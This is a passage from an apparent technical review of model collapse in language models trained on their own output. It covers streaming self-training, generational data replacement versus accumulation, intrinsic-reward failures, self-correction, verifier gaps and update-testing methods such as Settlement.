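The added loss was ten times as large when the same 33 chunks of human text came in bunches as when they were evenly spaced. Loss also rose less with 10% human text evenly spaced than with 31% in bunches. Across all six conditions, the added loss rises with the longest run without human text, although six conditions on one small model can't establish a general rule. The loss without any human text is lower here than the earlier 3.01 because this test used different, longer books.

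Some of the benefit of human text comes just from reading it. When human text replaced every eighth chunk but the model did not train on it, the final loss was 4.83 nats, compared with 6.40 when the model skipped those chunks. In a related comparison, the model that only read the human text was still about 1.4 nats worse than the control.

### Agents that train during a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps and reads a reply from its environment after each action. These replies frequently interrupt it, though its actions partly determine what they contain.

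Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained models while they worked on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent performs through text commands in at most 50 steps. Every five steps, the model took two gradient steps on its latest reasoning and action, on the environment's latest reply, or on a summary of its progress. The changes lasted only until the end of each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

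| Training during the task | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| Own text | 53.1 | 22.1 |
| Own text, repeats weighted less | 55.7 | 24.3 |
| Environment's replies | 51.0 | 21.7 |
| Environment's replies, repeats weighted less | 55.5 | 25.0 |

Plain training on the model's own text did not cause a collapse. The largest loss in the table is 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The model can make about ten updates on a task before it returns to its original weights, whereas the streams of Luo and colleagues had 105 updates.

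Training on the environment's replies was no safer than training on the model's own text. An agent that keeps opening the same empty drawer gets the same reply each time, so its behavior can make the training text repetitive even though the environment wrote the replies.

Failed attempts became repetitive early, so Wang and colleagues gave repeated tokens less weight. If a three-token sequence has already appeared f times in earlier updates, its tokens get a weight of 1/(1 + f), with a minimum of 0.05. A sequence that has appeared three times before counts a quarter as much as a new one. On failed tasks, this kept the KL divergence from the original model below 0.5, but with ordinary training it rose above 2.0. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems that take more steps, the method raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.8% to 62.7%.

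Weighting by repetition is less effective over a long stream. Luo and colleagues tried a version of it, and 1.56 of the original 2.89 nats of harm remained. Repetition is a useful warning sign, but new text can also make the model worse.

### Replacing old data or accumulating it

Model collapse across generations is a slower version of the same loop. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, and fine-tuned the next generation on those.

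Perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats, was 34 after training on the real text. Without any original data, perplexity in later generations was 20 to 28 points higher, a loss increase of about 0.5 to 0.6 nats. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. But those runs trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

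Shumailov and colleagues also show why rare outcomes disappear even if each model copies its training sample perfectly. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Each probability stays correct on average, as in the calculation above, but after enough generations only one outcome is left.

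This argument assumes that each generation's data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared that with keeping all earlier data, real and synthetic, and adding each new batch to it. For a linear model with d input features, T examples per batch and label noise σ², the expected error after n generations is σ²d/(T − d − 1) multiplied by

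- n, if new data replaces the old;
- 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, if the latest model writes a whole new dataset as large as the accumulated one;
- 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², if data accumulates.

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In generation n, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data, so its noise affects the model 1/n as much and the squared error 1/n² as much. The real data's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

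The researchers ran the same comparison on a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained from scratch on children's stories in each generation. Its loss was 1.82 nats in the first generation.

| Training data | Error factor, n = 10 | Error factor, n = 100 | GPT-2 loss, generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 10 | 100 | 2.39 |
| Larger dataset from the latest model | 2.93 | 5.19 | 2.18 |
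| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.74 |

The ranking matches the theory. More synthetic text slowed the degradation, but only the runs that kept the older data avoided it. Their loss fell below its starting value, probably because later generations trained on more text for more steps. Replacing the older data did far more harm when text was sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favors likely tokens. The loss then reached 5.82 by generation 4, compared with 1.75 when data accumulated.

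Accumulating data takes more and more compute, because each generation trains on everything that came before. *Collapse or Thrive* tested a way to limit this, in which data still accumulates but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, without the explosive losses that can occur when new data replaces the old.

A model that learns from a stream is closer to replacing its data than to accumulating it, because it trains on each chunk once and keeps only what its weights retain of the older text. To accumulate data, it would have to store earlier human text and keep training on it.

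### Collapse from a repeated random seed

Reusing a random seed is a more mundane cause of some fast collapses. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations on its own text, restarting from the original weights each time. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when every generation used the same seed, but ended at 0.95 when each generation used a new one.

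This happens because vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, uses the same random draws for all prompts in a batch that share a seed. The draws therefore favor the same words in unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the words more likely, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draws favor them again. Giving every prompt its own seed prevents this.

The flaw can't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, because they used beam search, which looks for highly probable text without random draws. Fixing the flaw also doesn't prevent every collapse. With independent seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, while the other three became incoherent within three generations. Those three still scored well on variety, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the failure.

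### Larger models over three rounds

The generational experiments above used models of at most a few billion parameters. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text began each sample. The larger model fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Loss on the original pretraining text rose by 0.05 to 0.08 nats. The larger model's benchmark score fell slightly more, but its predictions worsened less, so it's unclear from this comparison whether size helps.

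Training on a billion tokens of human text with the same settings raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the settings didn't cause the poor results with generated text. Selecting generated text by how predictable it was to the model didn't raise the smaller model above its starting score either. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on information that people build into the process.

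Both models collapsed by the frozen-model standard, but only mildly. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues also found a consistent drop in accuracy when they repeatedly continued pretraining on mostly synthetic data. Curating the data made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. Their software, collapsebench, lets other researchers run such tests under the same conditions.

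The OLMo-2 models wrote far more text than those in the 128K-token streams but degraded much less. One likely reason is that the updated model took over the writing only after every billion tokens, compared with every 1,024 in the streams. Within each billion-token round, a fixed model wrote all the text, much like the frozen writer in the first control. The first round changed the OLMo-2 models' loss by between −0.03 and +0.05 nats, not far from the 0.05 and 0.07 that remained with the frozen writer. The models and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the similarity suggests that frequent updates to the writer are more dangerous than large amounts of synthetic text.

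## Does an open-ended output space change how collapse looks?

When an image classifier with 1,000 classes collapses, its predictions concentrate on a few of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. It can still collapse, but in several ways, depending largely on how the training reward scores a response.

### Three ways to score the same response

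For a classifier, low entropy, a high top probability and agreement among samples nearly coincide, because all three are at their best when one class has all the probability. For text they come apart. Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 3, and it might respond in one of three ways:

- **Careful:** it works through the multiplication in 40 tokens and ends with 51.
- **Looping:** it arrives at 41 and then repeats "so the answer is 41" until it has written 400 tokens.
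- **Blunt:** it writes 41 in two tokens, without any working.

Suppose also that each of the two longer responses has ten tokens where the model gives two options equal probability, for an entropy of 0.69 each. The model gives each of the remaining tokens a probability of 0.99, for an entropy of 0.06. The blunt response has two tokens, both chosen from two equally likely options.

| Response | Average entropy per token | Total entropy | Probability of the whole text | Vote reward if most samples say 51 |
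|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, right | 0.22 | 8.6 | 0.0007 | 1 |
| Looping, wrong | 0.07 | 28.8 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Blunt, wrong | 0.69 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0 |

The looping response has the lowest average entropy because its 390 easy tokens dilute the ten uncertain ones. The blunt response has the highest probability because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. A majority vote considers only the final answer. It favors the careful response here, but it would favor the other two if most samples said 41.

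### Five rewards and how they failed

He and colleagues found the same weaknesses when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with five intrinsic rewards, after tuning the settings for each.

| Reward | Score for a response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
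| Token-level entropy | Average entropy per token, with a minus sign | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token probabilities from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the vote | Gradual decline |

They suggest that averaging over length would probably reduce the bias toward short answers. But the trajectory-level reward already does this by using the average log probability, and it led to repetition, which seems to have replaced the bias toward short answers.

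Self-certainty uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, not just that of the token written, which He and colleagues consider gentler than maximizing probability directly. A majority vote compares only final answers, so it doesn't reward easy tokens.

However, self-certainty does not always fail gradually. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate three times as high on several Qwen and Llama models, and self-certainty collapsed quickly in all of them. One model eventually wrote "Understanding" over and over. We can tell from the formula which shortcuts will raise the reward, but not how soon a model will start using them.

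### Does collapse in math spread to other tasks?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether collapse on one subject harms a model's performance on others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 math problems with three different rewards and compared each model before and after it collapsed. Besides math, the tests covered writing programs (LiveCodeBench), reasoning about what programs do (CRUX) and questions from 14 subject categories (MMLU-Pro). The table shows accuracy in percent.

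| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUX | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 71.2 | 11.0 | 38.9 | 47.2 |
| Self-certainty, before collapse | 68.4 | 25.9 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Self-certainty, after collapse | 2.8 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
| Entropy, before collapse | 76.6 | 26.4 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| Entropy, after collapse | 2.8 | 18.6 | 31.8 | 28.1 |
| Majority vote, before collapse | 73.4 | 26.2 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
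| Majority vote, after collapse | 2.8 | 24.4 | 52.8 | 50.2 |

All three models lost almost all their ability to give correct math answers. The two confidence rewards also did serious damage outside math, while majority voting did hardly any.

One problem in the paper, whose correct answer is 142, shows why. The model trained on majority votes simplified the fraction correctly and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but then put 0 in the answer box. The model trained on entropy repeated a line about simplifying the next fraction until it ran out of space. A tendency to repeat can ruin any kind of text, while putting the wrong number in the answer box matters only for tasks that use one.

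Judged against the frozen model, the model trained on majority votes had collapsed in math but improved on the other three tests. Someone who checked only its programming would conclude that the training had worked. Even the model trained on self-certainty beat the untrained one on LiveCodeBench.

So the damage can stay local when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the model can get the reward without changing its working. But it can also spread. In the majority-vote runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the working turned into nearly random text, and a model in that state would probably fail at programming too. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model and one training set, and longer training might have spread the damage.

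Other abilities can also get worse without any collapse. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on math with majority votes, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 57.3% to 48.0%. Training on the true answers instead lowered it to 47.5%, so bad pseudo-labels can't be the main cause, and the drop looks like ordinary forgetting.

### What entropy minimization leaves out

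A classifier can compute its entropy exactly by summing over its classes. A language model can't sum over every text it might write, so it has to estimate the entropy from samples. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive the correct gradient for models that write one token at a time. If Hₜ is the entropy at position t of a sampled text y, the entropy of the model's whole output is the expected value of Σ Hₜ, and its gradient is

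∇H = E[(Σ Hₜ) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇ Σ Hₜ]

The term with ∇log p(y) makes the model more likely to write texts with low total entropy. The other term makes the model more confident at each position of the texts it has already sampled. Earlier methods often kept only one of these terms. The usual method in speech recognition generates a single transcript and lowers the entropy along it, which omits the first term. Using token entropy only as a reinforcement learning reward omits the second term.

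Suppose a model generates two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability. After A the second token is certain, and after B it is one of two equally likely tokens. Lowering the entropy position by position changes nothing, because the gradient is zero when two tokens are equally likely. The full gradient, however, makes A more likely, because A leaves no uncertainty about the second token.

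Like a classifier's entropy gradient, the full gradient doesn't depend on whether A is right. It raises the probability of openings that lead to predictable text, and a phrase the model has already repeated twenty times is very predictable.

Huang and colleagues tested their version on Whisper, a speech-recognition model. For each recording, they trained the model for ten steps with 16 candidate transcripts per step, generated a final transcript, and restored the original weights. The table shows word error rates in percent, so lower is better.

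| Recordings | Frozen | One transcript, token entropy only | Full gradient, random samples | Full gradient, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of noise | 22.5 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Six non-native accents | 19.4 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| Seven languages | 24.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

The single-transcript method raised the error rate on Spanish-accented speech from 18.3% to 19.5%, while the full gradient lowered it to 17.6%. But the full gradient needs several samples. With only one, it was unstable and did worse than the single-transcript method.

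Some of the benefit in the last column may come from beam search rather than learning. On recordings with Gaussian noise, beam search without training cut the error rate from 27.4% to 24.7%, compared with 23.2% after adaptation. On Polish, beam search alone did better than adaptation.

In one example, the frozen model kept repeating the number 5 and adaptation stopped the repetition, whereas entropy rewards caused repetition in the math experiments. This difference is probably because Huang and colleagues compare transcripts by total entropy, not average entropy. In the multiplication example, the repetitive response has the lowest average entropy but by far the highest total. A recording also limits which transcripts are plausible much more than a math question limits the working.

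These results show that entropy minimization can help a model that writes sequences, but the reset after each recording leaves long streams untested.

### Learning from the question instead

Training on the user's text avoids the problem of degenerate outputs. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that entropy minimization ignores how each token depends on the earlier ones and can make language models worse. The paper's method, TLM, lowers the model's perplexity on the question and gives more weight to questions the model predicts poorly. It trains only small added matrices (LoRA), which caused less forgetting in the paper's experiments than updating all the weights.

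Since the user wrote the question, a model can't lower this loss by answering "0" to everything or by repeating itself.

But this training helps with the answer only if the gradients for question and answer don't conflict, as in the approximation by Xu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues used known answers to check this condition, and it held for 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs on Llama-3.1-8B. These results are averaged over each batch, though, so the gradients could still conflict on individual questions. Xu and colleagues adapt to one prompt at a time, which may be why they found a fixed step size so unreliable.

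Xu and colleagues also describe the problem in terms of probabilities. Training on a question raises the probability of the question itself. The right answer becomes more likely given the question only if the probability of the question and answer together rises by a larger factor. If the probability of the question doubles and that of the pair rises only 1.5 times, the right answer becomes a quarter less likely given the question.

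Hu and colleagues report improvements of at least 20% over the original models on specialist subjects. This is plausible because medical questions, for example, contain a lot of medical vocabulary and phrasing. It seems less likely that reading math questions will teach a model to solve them.

### ZeroSiam on pictures and on math

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, identify two shortcuts that lower a classifier's entropy without making it more accurate. The classifier can collapse onto a single class, or it can scale up all its logits. With two classes and logits of 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.58. Multiplying both logits by five cuts the entropy to 0.04 without changing the predicted class.

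Larger logits alone don't change a classifier's accuracy, but they do change what a language model writes when it samples. Multiplying the logits by five has the same effect as dividing the sampling temperature by five, so unlikely tokens almost disappear from the text.

ZeroSiam adds a small trainable layer just before the classifier's output layer and computes two predictions, one with the added layer and one without. Training lowers the entropy of the prediction that uses the added layer and penalizes any difference between the two predictions. ZeroSiam reports that the added layer changed most when the stream of pictures was most likely to cause collapse, and concludes that the layer absorbs the shortcuts.

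They also say that this design rules out collapsed solutions. The formula alone doesn't, because the loss would still be zero if both predictions gave every picture the same class with certainty. Any protection must come from how the weights change during training, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula. The table shows average accuracy in percent, across five image networks in the first three rows and four math benchmarks in the last.

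| Test | Frozen | Tent | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by class | 29.0 | 30.9 | 52.9 |
| Fifteen corruptions mixed together | 29.9 | 14.3 | 44.2 |
| Training only on pictures the frozen model got wrong | 29.0 | 21.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math | 24.6 | 25.4 | 28.6 |

The third row is the most surprising because accuracy on the full set rose by 23 points even though the frozen model had misclassified every image in the training stream. But the longest of these streams, the mixed one, had only 750,000 images, and ETA had also looked safe at that length.

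The language test provides much less evidence about collapse, because no method collapsed. Even Tent stayed within a point of the frozen model on three of the four benchmarks. ZeroSiam's largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 3.3% to 13.3%, or from one correct answer to four out of 30. Those three extra answers account for 2.5 points of the 3.9-point rise in its average. TLM averaged 25.4%, about the same as Tent, so training on the question had no clear advantage in math.

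### Does a larger output space make collapse less likely?

A model that can write almost anything is unlikely to start out giving the same useless answer to every question. This may delay collapse, but it doesn't prevent it, because the rewards depend on far fewer distinct outcomes than there are possible texts. Under a majority vote, thousands of different solutions can all earn the full reward by giving "0" as the final answer. A token-level reward scores one choice from the vocabulary at a time, so endless repetition can earn a high score whatever the question.

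There is better evidence that open-ended output gives a model more ways to fail unnoticed. Counting predicted classes reveals the usual collapse of a classifier, but no single count reveals every collapse in text. A program that looks for repeated phrases would miss the correct solutions that end in "0". Comparing final answers across problems would reveal those, but it might miss answers that are short, varied and wrong. And scores on the programming tests barely changed when the model trained on majority votes lost its ability to give correct answers in math.

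The extreme failures are hard for automatic checks to catch, but anyone who read a page of "Understanding" would know that something was wrong. A gradual decline is harder for people to spot because the text can still look normal. In these experiments, the researchers detected it mainly because they had the correct answers. If a model that writes essays or gives advice declined in the same way, they would have no correct answers to compare its output with. He and colleagues note that many general tasks also lack a clear rule for deciding when two answers agree.

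## Can self-correction and verification stop the drift?

External checks usually stop the drift, at least for the length of the experiments. Asking a model to reconsider its answer is much less reliable. Asking it to judge its own answers helps mainly when checking takes a different skill from answering.

Unlike exploration, a check can move a correct answer ahead of a more popular wrong one. In the earlier example, the wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the correct one with 0.3. If β is 1 and every answer that passes the check gets a reward of 1, one full update gives these probabilities:

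| Answers that pass the check | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong one | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Only the correct one | 0.26 | 0.54 |

If a check passes both the right and the wrong answer, the wrong one stays ahead by 4 to 3, however long training continues. So the check has to reject the mistakes the model makes.

### Revising without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 problems, so the first drop amounts to eight answers. GPT-3.5 lost about one percentage point on the full set of 1,319 problems, but its accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8%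 to 38.1%.

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this method, GPT-4's math score rose to 97.5%. The model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, because revision stopped once the answer was right.

If a model has accuracy a, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, revision changes its accuracy by

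(1 − a)f − as

At 60% accuracy, revision helps if f, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is more than 1.5 times s, the share of right answers it spoils, but at 95.5% f has to be more than 21 times s. If GPT-4 had spoiled 5% of its right answers, fixing every wrong one would not have made up for it.

Newer models that reason at length before answering are better at correcting errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B openly corrected planted errors in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on harder ones. It gave the right final answer without mentioning the error in another 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively.

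Models may catch planted errors more easily than their own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct a mistake in their own output that they corrected when it came from a user. The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for 14 open models. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the rate by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

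Some mistakes also show no visible sign that would prompt a model to stop and check. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reacting to a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from questioning a step that looks fine. Reasoning models did both, but ordinary models rarely questioned steps that looked fine. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest one.

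None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may revise better. Revision happens before the vote, so better revision would make pseudo-labels more accurate. But a majority-vote reward would still reinforce the mistakes the model doesn't notice.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Judging an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may take a long search, but checking a full grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's average score when a verifier's judgments reweight its answers. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects answers, the gap is

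accuracy among accepted answers − accuracy among all answers

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 67% of the accepted answers are right, which is a gap of 27 points over the original 40%. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 43% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is only 3 points.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a majority vote also counts as a verifier under this kind of definition. At the start of the TTRL run on AIME 2024, the vote was about 24 points more accurate than a single sample. That gap disappears once training has made all the samples agree.

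Song and colleagues found that the gap depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point for Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but didn't help the smaller models. They apparently couldn't check a grid reliably, although a program can do it easily.

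When the researchers repeatedly trained models on the answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance of finding a correct answer among many samples also fell, so the models were losing rare correct answers, as in majority-vote training.

### When the verifier shares the model's mistakes

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when a model from another family judged them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Reasoning training made two Qwen families more likely to accept their own wrong answers, although it improved their judgments of other families' answers.

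One likely reason is that newer models already check their work, so a further check by the same model finds little more. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from older Llama and Qwen models.

The comparison also favors outside verifiers because strong models have little room to improve. A model that is 90% accurate can gain at most 10 points from any verifier, so it gains little from checking itself but can help a weaker model much more. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at wrong answers. Six models judged their own and one another's mistakes on medical image questions without knowing which model had made them. Models were more likely to accept their own mistakes, even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier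 was and how hard each mistake was to spot.

Repeating the check doesn't help with mistakes the verifier always accepts. Suppose 40% of answers are right and always pass, 20% are wrong but always pass, and the other 40% are wrong and pass a tenth of the time. After one check, 62.5% of the surviving answers are right, and more checks can't raise that share above 66.7%. If the verifier had the same average error rate but its mistakes were independent across checks, three checks would raise the share to 91%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes this ceiling and recommends measuring a verifier on the generator's own errors, because it may catch other errors much more easily.

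### Training on the model's own verdicts

He et al. tested self-verification as a training reward on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For example, the numbers 2, 5 and 9 can be combined to reach a target of 47 as 5 × 9 + 2. Finding this solution takes some search, but checking it takes only two operations. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, and each model judged whether its own solutions were correct.

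Both models became more accurate than they did with the trajectory-level entropy reward. The researchers also trained a version on true answers for comparison. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit mistakes in its own judgments, but it later recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions rose throughout.

The rise in correct solutions is better evidence that the training worked than the recovery in reward accuracy, which could have happened without the model's judgment improving. If a model accepted everything it wrote, its reward accuracy would equal its share of correct solutions, and that share was increasing anyway.

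The wording of the verification prompt also mattered for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which learned with one prompt but not with another. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. It may have succeeded because it could follow the checking instructions reliably.

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward and argue that such rewards don't become less reliable as the model changes. That is true of a program that evaluates the arithmetic, but a model judging its own work can still be wrong in ways it learns to exploit. The experiment shows that self-judgment can outperform confidence when checking is easy. It gives little evidence about problems where finding and checking an answer require the same knowledge.

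### Letting a program influence the vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add a program to TTRL's majority vote. For each problem, their method does the following:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and software extracts the final answers.
2. For each solution, a verifier model writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. It sees the problem and the solution, with instructions not to assume that the solution is correct.
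3. An interpreter runs the program. If the result matches the solution's answer, the solution passes.
4. Each solution that passes counts as five votes in the best setting, and each of the others counts as one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label. Training then continues as in TTRL.

In the earlier vote, 12 appears five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Each solution that passes now counts as five votes. If 15 is correct and only the two solutions with 15 pass, it wins by ten votes to five. If one solution with 12 also passes, 15 still wins by ten to nine, but if two do, 12 wins by 13 to ten. If the correct answer is 20, which no sample contains, no weighting can select it.

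Tool verification did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three math benchmarks, although several differences were within the variation between runs. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024 for three of the models.

| Model | Frozen | TTRL | Checks by the same model | Checks by a separate coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
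| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The coding model solves only 1.7% of these problems itself, so it can't have improved the other models just by passing on its knowledge of mathematics. When it judged the math model's solutions without running code, accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 20.8% when it ran code. Using a separate judge and running code therefore both seem to help.

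Its verdicts were still poor. Only 39.4% of the math model's solutions that passed were correct, and 51.5% of the correct ones passed. These figures and the reported verifier accuracy of 73.2% imply that about 21% of all the solutions were correct. Rejecting every solution would have been more accurate, at 79%, but useless for choosing between answers. The verdicts helped because a solution that passed was almost twice as likely to be correct as an average one. Giving the solutions that passed more votes worked better than discarding all those that failed.

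False majorities became much more common as the problems got harder, but verification changed the winning answer less often. It did so on 12.9% of problems in MATH-500, 10.8% in AMC and 5.4% in AIME 2024. In the original TTRL experiment, which used a larger model, 63% of the initial AIME majorities were wrong. If the share was similar here, verification left most of the false majorities in place.

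A weak verifier can make results worse. A small Qwen model averaged 15.7% with TTRL but 14.3% with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters. The verifier often wrote code that just printed the proposed answer, so its check repeated any mistake in that answer.

The clearest evidence that verification can prevent harm comes from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On these puzzles, TTRL alone lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but with a logic solver as the checking tool, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The math benchmarks provide less evidence about collapse because accuracy with ordinary TTRL stayed well above that of the frozen models.

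### Testing an update before keeping it

Checking answers doesn't help a model that trains on essays or conversations, which usually have no single correct answer. Settlement, the method that Luo and colleagues propose against the closed-loop harm in their streams, tests the update instead. It holds each proposed change δ back until it can calculate

A = L(q; W) − L(q; W + δ)

Here W is the current weights, q is a passage of human-written text, and L is the loss on that passage. Settlement keeps the update if A is zero or positive, meaning the changed model predicts the passage at least as well as the current one. For q, it uses newly arrived human text when available and otherwise text saved from the start of the stream.

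Settlement tests each update on top of those it has already accepted. This matters because updates that are harmless separately can do damage together. In one experiment on human text, all 113 updates passed when tested individually against the same starting weights, but applying them all at once made the loss 1.09 nats higher than making no updates.

The table shows the results on self-written text. "Added loss" is the model's loss at the end of the stream minus the loss of a copy that discarded those updates.

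| Model size | Added loss, all updates kept | Added loss, Settlement | Updates Settlement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.18 | 0.07 | 22 of 936 |
| 760 million | 1.26 | −0.02 | 18 of 312 |

Settlement prevented almost all the damage, and both remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. But it did so by rejecting 98% of the smaller model's updates and 94% of the larger one's. The models ended up about as good as if they had learned nothing from their own text.

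Settlement still allowed the model to learn from human text. On a stream of only human text, it kept 89 of 113 updates and lowered the loss by 0.053 nats compared with keeping none. Keeping all 113 lowered the loss by 0.045 nats, so the check removed some updates that weren't useful.

A simpler rule is to learn only from human text and never from the model's own. With accurate labels for the source of each chunk, a model trained this way ended at a loss of 3.807 nats, compared with 3.820 for Settlement. Settlement was clearly better only when at least 39% of the labels were wrong. For an ordinary text stream, recording whether a human or the model wrote each chunk may therefore be enough.

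### Agents that keep what they learn

Source labels can't help an agent choose among updates if all the updates come from its own actions. Luo and colleagues therefore tested a version of Settlement that keeps a batch of updates only if the changed model does better on a set of validation tasks.

They used WebShop, a simulated online store, and the household tasks in ALFWorld. The ALFWorld agents in the previous experiments returned to their original weights after each task, but these agents kept their changes. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over five runs for WebShop and three for ALFWorld. The ALFWorld figures are for the 134 tasks in the unseen set, which came after 140 others.

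| Test | Original weights | All updates kept | Settlement | Batches Settlement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-4B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 18.5 | 10 of 180 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B, smaller updates | 86.8 | 27.6 | 91.0 | 12 of 36 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B, larger updates | 86.8 | 18.7 | 90.0 | 7 of 36 |

At each update size, two of the three ALFWorld runs that kept every update completed none of the 134 tasks. The model that collapsed this severely has 27 billion parameters, more than any model in the earlier comparisons of size. Settlement completed at least 88% of the tasks in every run.

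The WebShop result depends on the measure. WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements, and the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.44 when the agent kept every update, compared with 0.38 for Settlement. The unchecked agent had the highest average score of the three, even though it completed the fewest tasks. The researchers also drew the validation and final tasks from the same pool without ensuring that the two sets didn't overlap, which may have helped Settlement.

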